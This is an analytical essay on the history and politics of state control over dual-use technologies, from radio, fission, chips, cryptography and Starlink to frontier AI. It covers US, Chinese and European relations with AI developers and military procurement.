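Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels had wanted government control of radio in peacetime too. In December 1916, before the country was at war, he asked Congress to buy every commercial station within two years. His main technical argument was that radio signals interfere with one another, so somebody has to control who transmits. In a letter he apparently never sent, *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson*, Daniels (1917) called radio a "natural Government monopoly". He also feared stations under foreign influence, and the largest commercial operator, American Marconi, was a subsidiary of a British company.

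Companies and many radio engineers objected that the government would destroy private invention if it both regulated and competed with them. The bill was still in committee when war came, so Daniels used his wartime budget instead. In May 1918 the Navy bought the stations and patents of the Federal Telegraph Company for $1.6 million, and it later bought Marconi's coastal stations. Howeth describes the anger over these purchases in December 1918, when Daniels asked Congress to make the arrangement permanent. A congressman accused him of spending public money on a purchase the committee had refused to approve.

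By then the war was over, and the Republicans, who favoured private industry, had won both houses of Congress. On 16 January 1919 the committee voted unanimously to shelve the bill. Wilson approved the return of the stations that July, and the Navy gave up control on 1 March 1920, almost three years after taking it. The Navy kept the coastal stations it had bought, and for years it also carried commercial messages where private companies had no suitable stations.

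Patent owners had to wait for their money. The Navy had asked manufacturers to build equipment that infringed other companies' patents, and in March 1918 the Supreme Court held the manufacturers liable. When they threatened to stop production, Franklin D. Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the navy, promised one of them that the government would take responsibility. In July Congress limited patent owners to suing the government. That rule survives in section 1498, the law that would let the Pentagon use a developer's patents today. After the war seven firms claimed $14.9 million. A government board recommended about $2.9 million for all claimants, roughly 7 per cent of what the equipment had cost, according to Howeth. Congress left most claimants to pursue their claims in court.

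### How the Navy helped create RCA

The Navy still wanted to keep Britain from dominating world communications. In early 1919 Marconi's British company was negotiating with General Electric for exclusive use of its Alexanderson alternator, the best long-distance transmitter available. Marconi's company offered just over $3 million for 24 of them. Two naval officers, Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, met General Electric's directors in April and persuaded them to break off the talks. The officers appealed to the directors' patriotism, and Bullard told Owen Young of General Electric that President Wilson was personally interested.

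General Electric had spent over $1 million on the alternator and now had no buyer. With the officers' help, it drafted a plan for an American radio company with a monopoly authorised by Congress. Daniels would not commit to the plan, so General Electric went ahead without a government charter. It bought out the British shareholders, who sold partly because they thought Congress might ban foreign control of radio stations. It founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on 17 October 1919.

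RCA took over American Marconi's stations, patents and staff. Its articles of incorporation allowed only US citizens to be directors or officers, limited foreigners to 20 per cent of the voting stock, and let the board invite government participation. Bullard attended most of its early board meetings to present the government's views, but he could not run the company. According to Howeth, the Navy's control over radio policy began to decline rapidly when Daniels failed to support his officers.

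War explains the seizure of the stations much better than rivalry does. The Navy took them on the first day of the war and had to return them after it ended, even though officials were by then more worried than ever about competition from Britain, a wartime ally. The government relied on a private American company to compete with the British instead of creating a state monopoly.

### Fission and the fear of a German bomb

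In December 1938 in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the physics, and laboratories in several countries repeated the experiment within weeks of hearing about it. No company owned the knowledge, so governments had no equivalent of Marconi or the Wrights to bargain with.

Refugees from Europe persuaded the US government to fund research on nuclear fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, had patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt that fission might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Roosevelt set up a committee,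 and in February 1940 the Army and Navy provided $6,000 for experiments at Columbia University.

American spending on nuclear research remained small until British scientists concluded in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible and might be ready in time to affect the war. They also expected Germany to be working on one. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort that October. The Army took over the industrial work in the summer of 1942, and in September General Leslie Groves took command of what became the Manhattan Project. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944 and had cost roughly $2 billion by the end of the war.

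The government used contracts, compulsory purchase of land and wartime secrecy rules, and had no need to seize an existing industry. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, while the government owned the plant and everything it produced. Secrecy rules kept most scientists from knowing what other groups were doing. Szilard, who had done much to start the programme, had little say in it. Groves distrusted him enough to try to have him interned.

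An American intelligence mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies to look for German nuclear research. In November 1944 it captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg, which indicated that Germany was nowhere near making an atomic bomb. Further discoveries in the spring of 1945 showed that German physicists had not even achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

The American programme didn't slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos once he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The Army tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two more on Japan in August. Szilard and about 70 other scientists had signed a petition urging restraint, but it never reached President Truman.

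Fear of a German bomb had started the Manhattan Project, but evidence that there was no race with Germany came too late to change much. By 1945 thousands of people and several factories were working towards a bomb that was nearly finished, and there were other reasons to continue. The war with Japan was still going on, officials expected to have to account for $2 billion of secret spending, and some of them saw the bomb as a source of power over the Soviet Union.

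### Was it the race or the war?

Germany's nuclear programme suggests that war alone was not enough to make a state commit fully to a new technology. Germany went to war in September 1939 with excellent physicists and an army uranium project, but in 1942 the authorities decided against a full-scale effort to build a bomb. They doubted it could be ready in time to affect the war, and German scientists generally thought they were ahead of the Americans. American officials also thought Germany was ahead, and they responded by spending far more. The comparison is imperfect because Germany had less industrial capacity to spare.

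The timing in the United States also suggests that the race mattered. Roosevelt approved the larger effort two months before Pearl Harbor, when the country was not yet formally at war. War then let the government commit vast sums with almost no public debate. Without the fear of a German bomb, the United States would probably have started later, and even with that fear it would probably have struggled to build whole secret towns in peacetime.

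In aviation, rivalry could increase state purchases without a war. France and Germany feared each other, and each had well over a hundred military aircraft when war broke out in 1914. Neither had to take over its aircraft makers to build its fleet. The United States, which had no dangerous neighbour, had bought very few military aircraft by then. The historian Tom Crouch, quoted in Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015), writes that America had fallen far behind Europe by 1917. American airmen went into combat in European designs, apart from some naval crews in Curtiss flying boats.

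### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress made fission a state monopoly in peacetime, when no other country had a bomb. Officials were planning for this by 1944, when the government's wartime research office drafted a bill for a twelve-member commission with power over nuclear plants and materials, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher.

The first bill to reach Congress, the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, would have let serving officers hold the top posts and imposed severe penalties for leaks. The Army and Groves supported it, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the leading science administrators of the war. But many scientists who had built the bomb feared that military oversight would damage research. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how they became political activists and campaigned against the bill. Truman eventually withdrew his support,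 and a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon, which put civilians in charge, took its place. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the original version of McMahon's bill reflected the scientists' views.

In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had sought atomic secrets. Congress then tightened the secrecy rules in the atomic energy bill and gave the military a formal advisory role. Truman signed the law on 1 August. It established civilian control, as the scientists had wanted, but with much less openness than they had sought.

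The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) provided for "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material". A new Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians took over the Army's plants and laboratories in January 1947. Companies could run the plants as contractors but could not own them or the fuel. The law barred patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for making fissionable material, and revoked existing ones with compensation. Even Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb, lost access to American work under the Act's automatic secrecy rule. The commission made the weapons, and the president decided when to deliver them to the armed forces.

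American law on nuclear technology became looser as the Soviet Union caught up, so rivalry does not always tighten state control. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and *Atomic Energy Acts* links the changed political climate of 1954 to the end of the American monopoly. There was now less to protect by keeping civilian technology secret, and companies wanted to build power stations. In August 1954 Congress let them own reactors under licence, but the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964 and has never given up its monopoly on nuclear weapons.

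## When did dual-use technology stay in private hands?

Integrated circuits, public-key cryptography and satellite internet all stayed mostly in private hands, although the US government badly wanted each of them. It never owned any of the three industries, but it got early supplies of chips, controlled encryption exports for years, and eventually gained a way to restrict a satellite service during a war.

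### Integrated circuits and their first customer

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. Transistors are the most important components of integrated circuits, or chips, which combine many electronic components on one piece of a semiconductor such as silicon. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) reports that Bell feared the military would classify the transistor, so it told the military only a week before the public announcement. Bell could wait this long because it had paid for the research itself.

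Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first working circuit made entirely of semiconductor parts on 28 August 1958, without government funding. The Army, Navy and Air Force were each funding other ways to shrink electronics, and Kilby's circuit fitted none of their programmes. The Air Force nevertheless gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to develop it. In 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to mass-produce such circuits with a process his company already used for transistors.

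Civilian customers were slow to buy integrated circuits. Early chips cost many times as much as the parts they replaced, and IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided not to use them in its new System/360 computers. Size and weight mattered more in a missile. The Computer History Museum's *1962* describes a demonstration computer for the Air Force in which 587 chips replaced 8,500 transistors and other components. In 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the prototype of its Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile.

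Slomovic reproduces figures that the economist John Tilton compiled on what happened next. They cover purchases by NASA, the CIA and some civilian agencies as well as the armed forces, and the federal figures up to 1964 are estimates.

| Year | Total US shipments of integrated circuits | Federal purchases | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
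| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

Between 1964 and 1968, federal purchases a little more than tripled, while purchases by other buyers grew about 33-fold, from $6 million to $197 million. Electronics World (1965) put the military share for 1964 lower, at about 65 per cent. NASA's purchases may explain part of the difference, and some industrial customers may have built the chips into equipment for the government.

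Falling prices brought in civilian buyers, who ended the government's dominance of the chip market. Many chips had cost over $100 when the government was the only customer, but by 1965 a factory could buy some common types for a dollar. Military orders had helped to bring prices down, because companies learned to make chips more cheaply as they made more of them.

Even when the government was the only buyer of chips, it had no right to stop companies from selling them to others. It did influence what companies made, by setting demanding technical standards and wanting a second company to be able to make each important part. This second-supplier policy spread know-how through the industry, which made the government less dependent on any one supplier but also created more companies looking for civilian customers.

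By 1973 federal agencies were buying only 6 per cent of American semiconductors, down from 48 per cent in 1960. Chipmakers now found military orders unattractive because the Pentagon wanted chips that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation, and wanted the same chips for as long as a weapon stayed in service. In 1979 the Pentagon started its own programme to develop fast military chips, and the programme's cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out, partly because they feared that secrecy rules would limit their commercial sales.

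### The fight over public-key cryptography

With older codes, two people exchanging secret messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography gives each person a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner's private key can decrypt it, so strangers can communicate securely. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea in 1976. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre, calls their work the foundation of most security protocols in regular use.

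Until then the NSA had largely had the subject to itself. It was already influencing commercial encryption through the Data Encryption Standard, which the government proposed in 1975 and based on an IBM design. IBM's original keys were 128 bits long, but the standard's were 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so the change divided that number by 2<sup>72</sup>, or almost five billion trillion. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) notes that some of the NSA's other suggestions strengthened the standard against a kind of attack that few people outside the agency knew about.

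The NSA could not influence university researchers in the same way. In 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, warned a professional society that papers at its upcoming symposium might break arms export law. The NSA's director later said Meyer had acted on his own, and a Senate committee agreed. The symposium went ahead, although professors presented some students' papers so that their universities would defend them.

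Secrecy orders worked no better. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later, the Patent Office forbade him to disclose how it worked, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew both orders within the year.

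Officials then tried to control the funding. In 1980 the NSA objected to two research proposals before the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university science, and offered to fund the work instead. That would have given the NSA a chance to review the research for secrets. After a White House-level decision, both agencies continued to fund cryptography. The foundation gave Leonard Adleman, one of the applicants, his grant on the condition that it could review any potentially secret results for up to 60 days before publication.

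A committee of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's lawyer sought a compromise. It rejected compulsory review and proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA while also submitting them to journals. Davida, the only dissenter, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and it could not have stopped an author who refused to take part.

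By the 1990s companies wanted encryption in ordinary products. AT&T announced an encrypted telephone in 1992, which worried officials who relied on wiretaps. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls with a secret NSA method while the government kept copies of the keys for authorised wiretaps. Almost every written comment on the plan opposed it. The government still adopted it in 1994, but only as a voluntary standard, and few private buyers wanted encryption that the government could unlock.

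Export rules lasted longest because the US government could impose them without the researchers' consent. It treated most encryption with keys longer than 40 bits as a munition, so an American company had to sell a weaker product abroad or seek a licence. Foreign competitors didn't face the same limit. In January 2000, with online commerce growing and courts questioning the rules, the Clinton administration let companies export most retail encryption products after a single technical review.

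The NSA changed its approach in the mid-1990s, when it began actively helping to protect private communications, according to *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). During the 2000s, however, it also promoted a standard algorithm that its codebreakers could defeat. The agency could no longer forbid strong encryption, but its expertise still let it influence how others built encryption.

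The NSA seemed to start with an advantage, since the field had only a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. But they worked at universities that expected them to publish, and the NSA didn't control their funding. Once a paper was out, a competent programmer with an ordinary computer could use the method it described.

### Starlink and the question of the switch

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, provides internet service through Starlink, a network of thousands of satellites in low orbit. Ukraine's army came to depend on it after Russia invaded in February 2022. SpaceX initially provided the service through private donations and a contract with a US foreign aid agency, according to BusinessLIVE's *Musk’s Starlink secures Pentagon contract for Ukraine satellite* (2023). In October 2022, Musk said the service was costing SpaceX $20 million a month and that the company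 could not fund it indefinitely.

A month earlier, Ukraine had asked for Starlink support to attack Russian warships at Sevastopol in Crimea. Musk refused because he feared a nuclear response. He was free to refuse because he had no military contract at the time (Fortune, 2023). SpaceX later limited Ukraine's use of Starlink for attacks, and its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the service was "never, never meant to be weaponized" (*Pentagon confirms it's buying SpaceX Starlink services for Ukraine*).

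American officers worried that a company might do the same to them. They considered a type of contract dating from the 1950s that would stop satellite operators from cutting off service in wartime, according to GovExec's *Pentagon Looking to Make Sure SpaceX Doesn’t Abandon Them in War* (2024). Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, wanted future contracts to state that the military might use its purchases in war.

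The Pentagon began buying Starlink service for Ukraine in June 2023 but kept the terms secret. One Ukrainian military expert, quoted in Ukrinform's *Musk will do no harm*, said the Pentagon had bought terminals "that Musk will not be able to turn off". Another only assumed that the American military now largely controlled the system. By December 2024 the Pentagon was paying to connect 3,000 terminals in Ukraine to Starshield, a more secure military version of Starlink, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024).

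These arrangements seem to have given the US government the power that Musk had used in 2022. On the night of 13 October 2026, Ukrainian military terminals on fast-moving vehicles and drones began losing their connection. Service returned on 15 October, but only at speeds up to 160 kilometres an hour, which hampers interceptor drones. Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order to limit service came from inside the White House and went to the Pentagon (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). At the time, Washington was reportedly pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries.

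The White House called the disruption to Ukraine's Starshield service a "technical malfunction", and a senior official denied that Trump had asked for it, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky appealed to Musk and said the limits were political. YAC News' *Senator who regrets confirming Hegseth demands Pentagon investigation into Ukraine Starshield outage* (2026) reports that Musk said the American military, and ultimately Trump, controlled such restrictions. A week later, officials were still giving conflicting explanations, according to PBS News' *Trump administration offers mixed messages on limits to Ukraine's Starshield access* (2026).

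Musk had an obvious reason to blame the government, but the officials' account supports his claim that it had the power to cut service. It is still unclear who gave the order and whether SpaceX could have refused it. SpaceX runs the satellites, so it presumably can still cut service itself. The contracts may therefore have given the government the power to shut the system down without taking that power from SpaceX, and Ukraine, which needed the service most, had no control over either of them.

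### Leung's model

In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) asks whether such stories follow a pattern. Leung studies "strategic general purpose technologies", which are useful across the economy, potentially very valuable and important to national security. The state, firms and researchers compete over them. The state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's dangers, while firms want profit and researchers want to pursue their research.

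Their power depends on who has research money and the ability to innovate, who can change the law, and whom public opinion constrains. In Leung's model, this balance changes over three phases:

1. **Emergence and promise.** Researchers make the basic discoveries, and the state pays for most of the work because the commercial prospects are too uncertain for private investors.
2. **Commercialisation and proliferation.** Firms take over the funding and most of the innovation. The state becomes a customer, and it starts to worry about rivals and misuse.
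3. **Consolidation and contestation.** A few firms dominate the market. Often after an alarming event, the state uses its power over the law to win back influence.

The state and the firms need each other more as the technology matures, but they also have more to fight about. The state depends on the firms' products while trying to keep those products from its enemies. Researchers gradually lose influence because firms employ them and the law restricts what they can share.

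Leung tests the model on American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. The model predicts seven changes in relationships, and in her summary 16 of the 21 comparisons across the three cases match. Leung says the cases prompted some refinements to the model, so they are not an independent test. Three of the five mismatches are in aerospace. She attributes them mainly to the industry's military origins and the companies' dependence on government orders, which made both firms and researchers less likely to quarrel with the state.

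AI is a fairer test of Leung's model, because she made her predictions seven years before the disputes of 2026. She expected the state to use export controls against AI firms, and it used them against Anthropic in June. But she also expected such controls to work poorly on software, as they had with encryption. The June order worked within hours because Anthropic could switch its AI models off. Her doubt therefore applies better to models with published weights.

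She was less accurate about which firms would work with the military. She expected some famous AI companies to refuse on principle while less visible contractors supplied the state. By 2026 Google and OpenAI were supplying the Pentagon, and even Anthropic's dispute with it was over terms, not whether to sell.

Leung's prediction that researchers would lose influence went against the prevailing view in 2019, soon after Google's staff had forced the company out of Project Maven. Researchers do seem to have lost influence as a political group, since protests did not stop Google's 2026 Pentagon deal. The prediction has held up less well for leading researchers as individual employees, who can still hurt a company by leaving. Leung also expected softer limits on research, such as review before publication. In 2026, the NSA reportedly made a request about cryptography that resembles such a limit.

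Accounts differ somewhat on how unusual AI's origins are. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, contrasts AI with the internet, which grew out of a Pentagon network that carried its first message in 1969. Private firms built the leading AI models with their own money, and nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024 came from industry. Kim argues that governments therefore lack both influence over AI and knowledge of where it is going. The point about knowledge is stronger than the historical contrast, because private companies also invented the transistor and the integrated circuit, and the US government, as Leung notes, paid for much of the early research in AI.

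### Six technologies compared

The table uses the same four lags as the wartime cases, all counted from the first working demonstration. For satellite internet, the count starts with the launch of SpaceX's first Starlink test satellites in February 2018. The first contract is a December 2018 agreement with the Air Force to test the service.

| Technology and starting year | Contract lag | Direction lag | Monopoly lag | Return lag |
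|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, 1896 | About 4 years in Britain, 7 in the United States | About 20½ years | About 20½ years, for the war only | About 23½ years |
| Aeroplane, 1903 | 4 years 2 months | About 13½ years | No monopoly | Firms stayed private |
| Nuclear fission, 1938 | 1 year 2 months | 3 years 8 months | 7 years 7 months | 15 years 8 months, for civilian reactors only |
| Integrated circuit, 1958 | Under a year | Never, for the industry as a whole | No monopoly | Nothing to return |
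| Public-key cryptography, 1976 | Below zero, since a federal grant supported the work | At once for exports, never for general use at home | No monopoly | About 23 years, for exports |
| Satellite internet, 2018 | About 10 months | Between 5 and 9 years, for the military service in Ukraine | No monopoly | Not returned |

The direction lag for satellite internet is a range because the Pentagon may have gained power over the service in the secret 2023 contract, but the first public evidence that it used that power came in October 2026.

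Early state funding poorly predicts later state control. The government paid for integrated circuits sooner after their invention than it paid for fission after its discovery, yet it took over only fission. Since the Second World War it has bought or funded new technologies quickly, so a frontier developer's first military contract is weak evidence of whether the state will eventually run the company.

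### Which conditions went with a takeover?

War is the clearest condition for state control, since the aeroplane, radio and fission all came under state direction in wartime. The Cold War created much of the early demand for chips, but the government never took over the chipmakers. For now, this condition favours slower state control of AI. The United States used AI in its 2026 war with Iran, but the war did not lead the government to take charge of developers' production. This condition could also change faster than any other.

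Deep government control of a technology is easier when the government is the only buyer, as with fission, where for years nobody else had much use for the product. But being the only buyer at first isn't enough. The government was the only buyer of integrated circuits in 1962, and by 1967 it no longer bought most of them. AI clearly falls on the side of private control, because Pentagon contracts are tiny compared with a large developer's commercial sales.

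Secrecy helped the government keep control of fission because most of the important work took place at sites it ran. Public-key cryptography escaped government control because its inventors published it. AI falls between these two cases. American developers guard their best weights and methods, so a state would have only a few places to secure or search, but Chinese companies publish the weights of models that are only some months behind the best.

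Whether the state gained control of a technology seems to have depended more on who employed the experts than on how many there were. Few people understood fission in 1939 or cryptography in 1977, but the state recruited most of the physicists it needed and failed to control the cryptographers. AI has far more specialists than either field had then, which favours private control, but a handful of companies employ many of the best. A state could pressure those companies far more easily than the NSA could pressure dozens of independent professors.

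AI's need for large, fixed facilities is its closest resemblance to the technologies that states took over. The Navy could seize radio stations because their owners could not hide or move them, and the plutonium works at Hanford needed land, water and thousands of workers. A cluster that trains frontier models needs about as much electricity as a city, and officials can find it easily. Models with published weights are closer to cryptography, which needed no such facilities, although the largest still need dozens of specialised chips to run.

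Frontier AI therefore clearly meets one of the five conditions, partly meets two (secrecy and concentrated expertise), and does not meet the other two. Satellite internet is probably the closest precedent for a developer-hosted model. SpaceX still owns Starlink, runs the satellites and sells the service to the public, but officials can apparently restrict the service they pay for. The Commerce Department had similar power over Anthropic's models for 18 days, although it was not the customer.

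### How far six cases can be trusted

Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and six cases can cover at most six of those. Fission involved war, secrecy and large plants all at once, so nobody can tell from that case how much each contributed. Someone who chose penicillin, jet engines or satellite navigation instead might weigh the conditions differently. All six histories are mainly American, and a state with weaker courts or fewer private investors might have taken more from private hands.

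Famous technologies are a biased sample too. People write histories of inventions that reached the public, and much less about those that a state kept secret or stopped early. For example, James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had the basic idea of public-key cryptography by 1970, and his colleagues soon found practical methods, but GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997. Its monopoly ended after about six years only because researchers elsewhere made the same discovery. If they had not, public-key cryptography would not be listed among the technologies that escaped state control, and few people would know that a state had kept it.

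The choice of starting date can also change the results. Counting cryptography from Ellis's idea adds six years to its lags. Satellite phones could carry data, slowly, two decades before Starlink, and the Pentagon was already a major customer for them. The choice matters even more for AI. If the count starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the US government took about three and a half years to first decide who could use a frontier model, slightly less time than it took to take charge of fission. The lag is six years if the count starts with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and about seventy if it starts with the first AI programs of the 1950s, which is longer than for any of the six technologies.

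## Do China and Europe follow the same path?

China and Europe have both drawn AI developers closer to the state, but neither has followed the American path. The Chinese government could already steer its technology companies before the AI race began, while European governments mainly want suppliers that no foreign government can cut off.

Comparing the United States, China and Europe is a rough test of the race explanation. If rivalry between states is the main cause of developers' ties to the state, those ties should be similar in the United States and China, which compete at the frontier, and weaker in Europe, which has none of the leading developers. If political systems matter more, the ties should differ between the United States and China.

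### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian companies, universities and laboratories to build military strength, and of moving military technology into the civilian economy. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT came out.

China's military-civil fusion appears messier in procurement records than its name suggests. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, awarded in 2023 and 2024. At least 1,560 organisations won a contract. Eleven of the top fifteen were still state-owned companies and research institutes with old military ties. But among organisations that won at least two contracts, newer suppliers from outside the traditional defence sector won 764, more than either of the older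 groups. The policy has clearly given the PLA more suppliers to choose from, but these figures don't show whether they include the companies training China's best models.

### How Beijing steers its developers

The Cairo Review argues that "state steering" describes China better than nationalisation does, because the Chinese government has so many ways to influence companies that it rarely needs to seize them.

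| Tool | How it works | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A developer must pass a security assessment and register a public chatbot with the internet regulator | A say over release, largely about political content |
| Procurement | Ministries and state-owned companies buy AI services | A large customer's influence |
| Computing allocation | The state builds data centres and subsidises or leases out capacity | Power to favour some developers over others |
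| Party channels | Communist Party committees work inside companies, and officials give informal guidance | A way to give instructions without publishing an order |
| State-owned partners | State-owned companies invest in developers and join them in national projects | Influence over what developers work on |

A small shareholding can also give the state influence over a company. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

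A Chinese developer would also have little legal protection if it refused to help. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. No Chinese developer is known to have fought its government in court as Anthropic did. Perhaps none has wanted to refuse, or any disputes stayed private.

A report by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China says more bluntly that China's AI developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". It cites state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, which help developers sell at a loss. That support surely gives the state influence, but subsidies are poor evidence that officials direct a company's daily work.

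It can also be hard to tell the government's wishes from a company's own caution. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, reports that Chinese companies refused to meet a visiting American delegation in July, which observers read as a sign of Beijing's new approach to technology diplomacy. But Washington was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models at the time, so the companies had their own reasons to stay away.

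Beijing, like Washington, has limited power over developers because the best engineers may leave a company that spends its time reporting to ministries. The Cairo Review therefore expects Beijing to tighten licensing or demand access to models well before it takes over a developer.

### What the army has tried to buy

The PLA wants commercial language models. The earliest request in the House report, from October 2024, was for models from Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, to use in a military office network. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the PLA sought servers in later notices that could run DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models for a command system, as well as a model to help military doctors write medical records.

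Other requests are closer to combat. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe notices for DeepSeek-based systems to control groups of unmanned vehicles and to support "psychological attack". In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek on "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House report quotes the same two phrases from a notice dated 10 July. The two notices might be for separate ranges or for two stages of one project, so counting published examples could overstate demand.

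Few public procurement notices mention DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of notices over six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. A Reuters review published in the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen that named DeepSeek and only one that named Qwen. But much of what the PLA buys is secret, so the true number could be far higher.

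These notices show what officers wanted, which is not always what they got. Reuters could not establish that all the products it found had been built, and the House committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau also cite some Chinese military researchers who found that one DeepSeek model was too large for small drones and that a more compact one sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

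### Does the army need the developer's help?

China mostly does not follow the same path. Most Chinese developers publish their weights (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*), so the PLA can download a model and run it without asking anyone. One notice from May required models from four developers to work entirely on an internal military network with no internet access. On such a network, a developer could not see how the army was using its model or switch it off.

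The contracts that Cheung and Lau traced went to other companies, which build tools around DeepSeek's models. One of the biggest winners was Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that sells computers with Huawei chips and comes from a coal-mining region. Airbnb uses Chinese models in much the same way, running customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. It told the House investigators that it had never paid a Chinese developer.

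Americans already accept this distinction when the model is American. After researchers linked to the PLA adapted Meta's Llama, the House Select Committee on China described Meta's technology as "co-opted" in *Moolenaar* (2024), without suggesting that Meta had helped. Keeping a model's weights private doesn't prevent this kind of use either. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI systems for defence.

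A contract with the developer itself, or company engineers working inside a military unit, would be good evidence of cooperation. The United States has plenty of both. For China, the strongest public claim is that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The House report understood the bureau to handle cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what anyone discussed.

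Two other American claims are weaker. In June 2025 a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services, but published no proof. A year later the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of "Chinese military companies" because they are affiliated with the ministry that oversees China's industrial and technology policy (Tang, 2026, *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding*). Such an affiliation is little evidence that a company works with the PLA, and both companies strongly reject the label (Liu, 2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*).

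The Cairo Review goes further than these doubts, saying there is "no evidence" that Chinese developers have been deeply involved in military work, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic. The Zhipu visits, which came to light later, are at least some evidence. A lawsuit forced the Pentagon to release hundreds of pages of its AI contracts, but nobody can force the PLA to do the same, so the lack of further evidence proves less than it would in the United States. The public record makes it certain that the PLA is interested in Chinese models. Close cooperation by their developers is plausible but unproven.

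### Europe's AI law leaves defence out

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious AI law in the West, but it doesn't apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion, in Article 2(3) (reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), covers private companies as well as armies. *Recital 24*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies it partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state, and partly by the role of international law in warfare.

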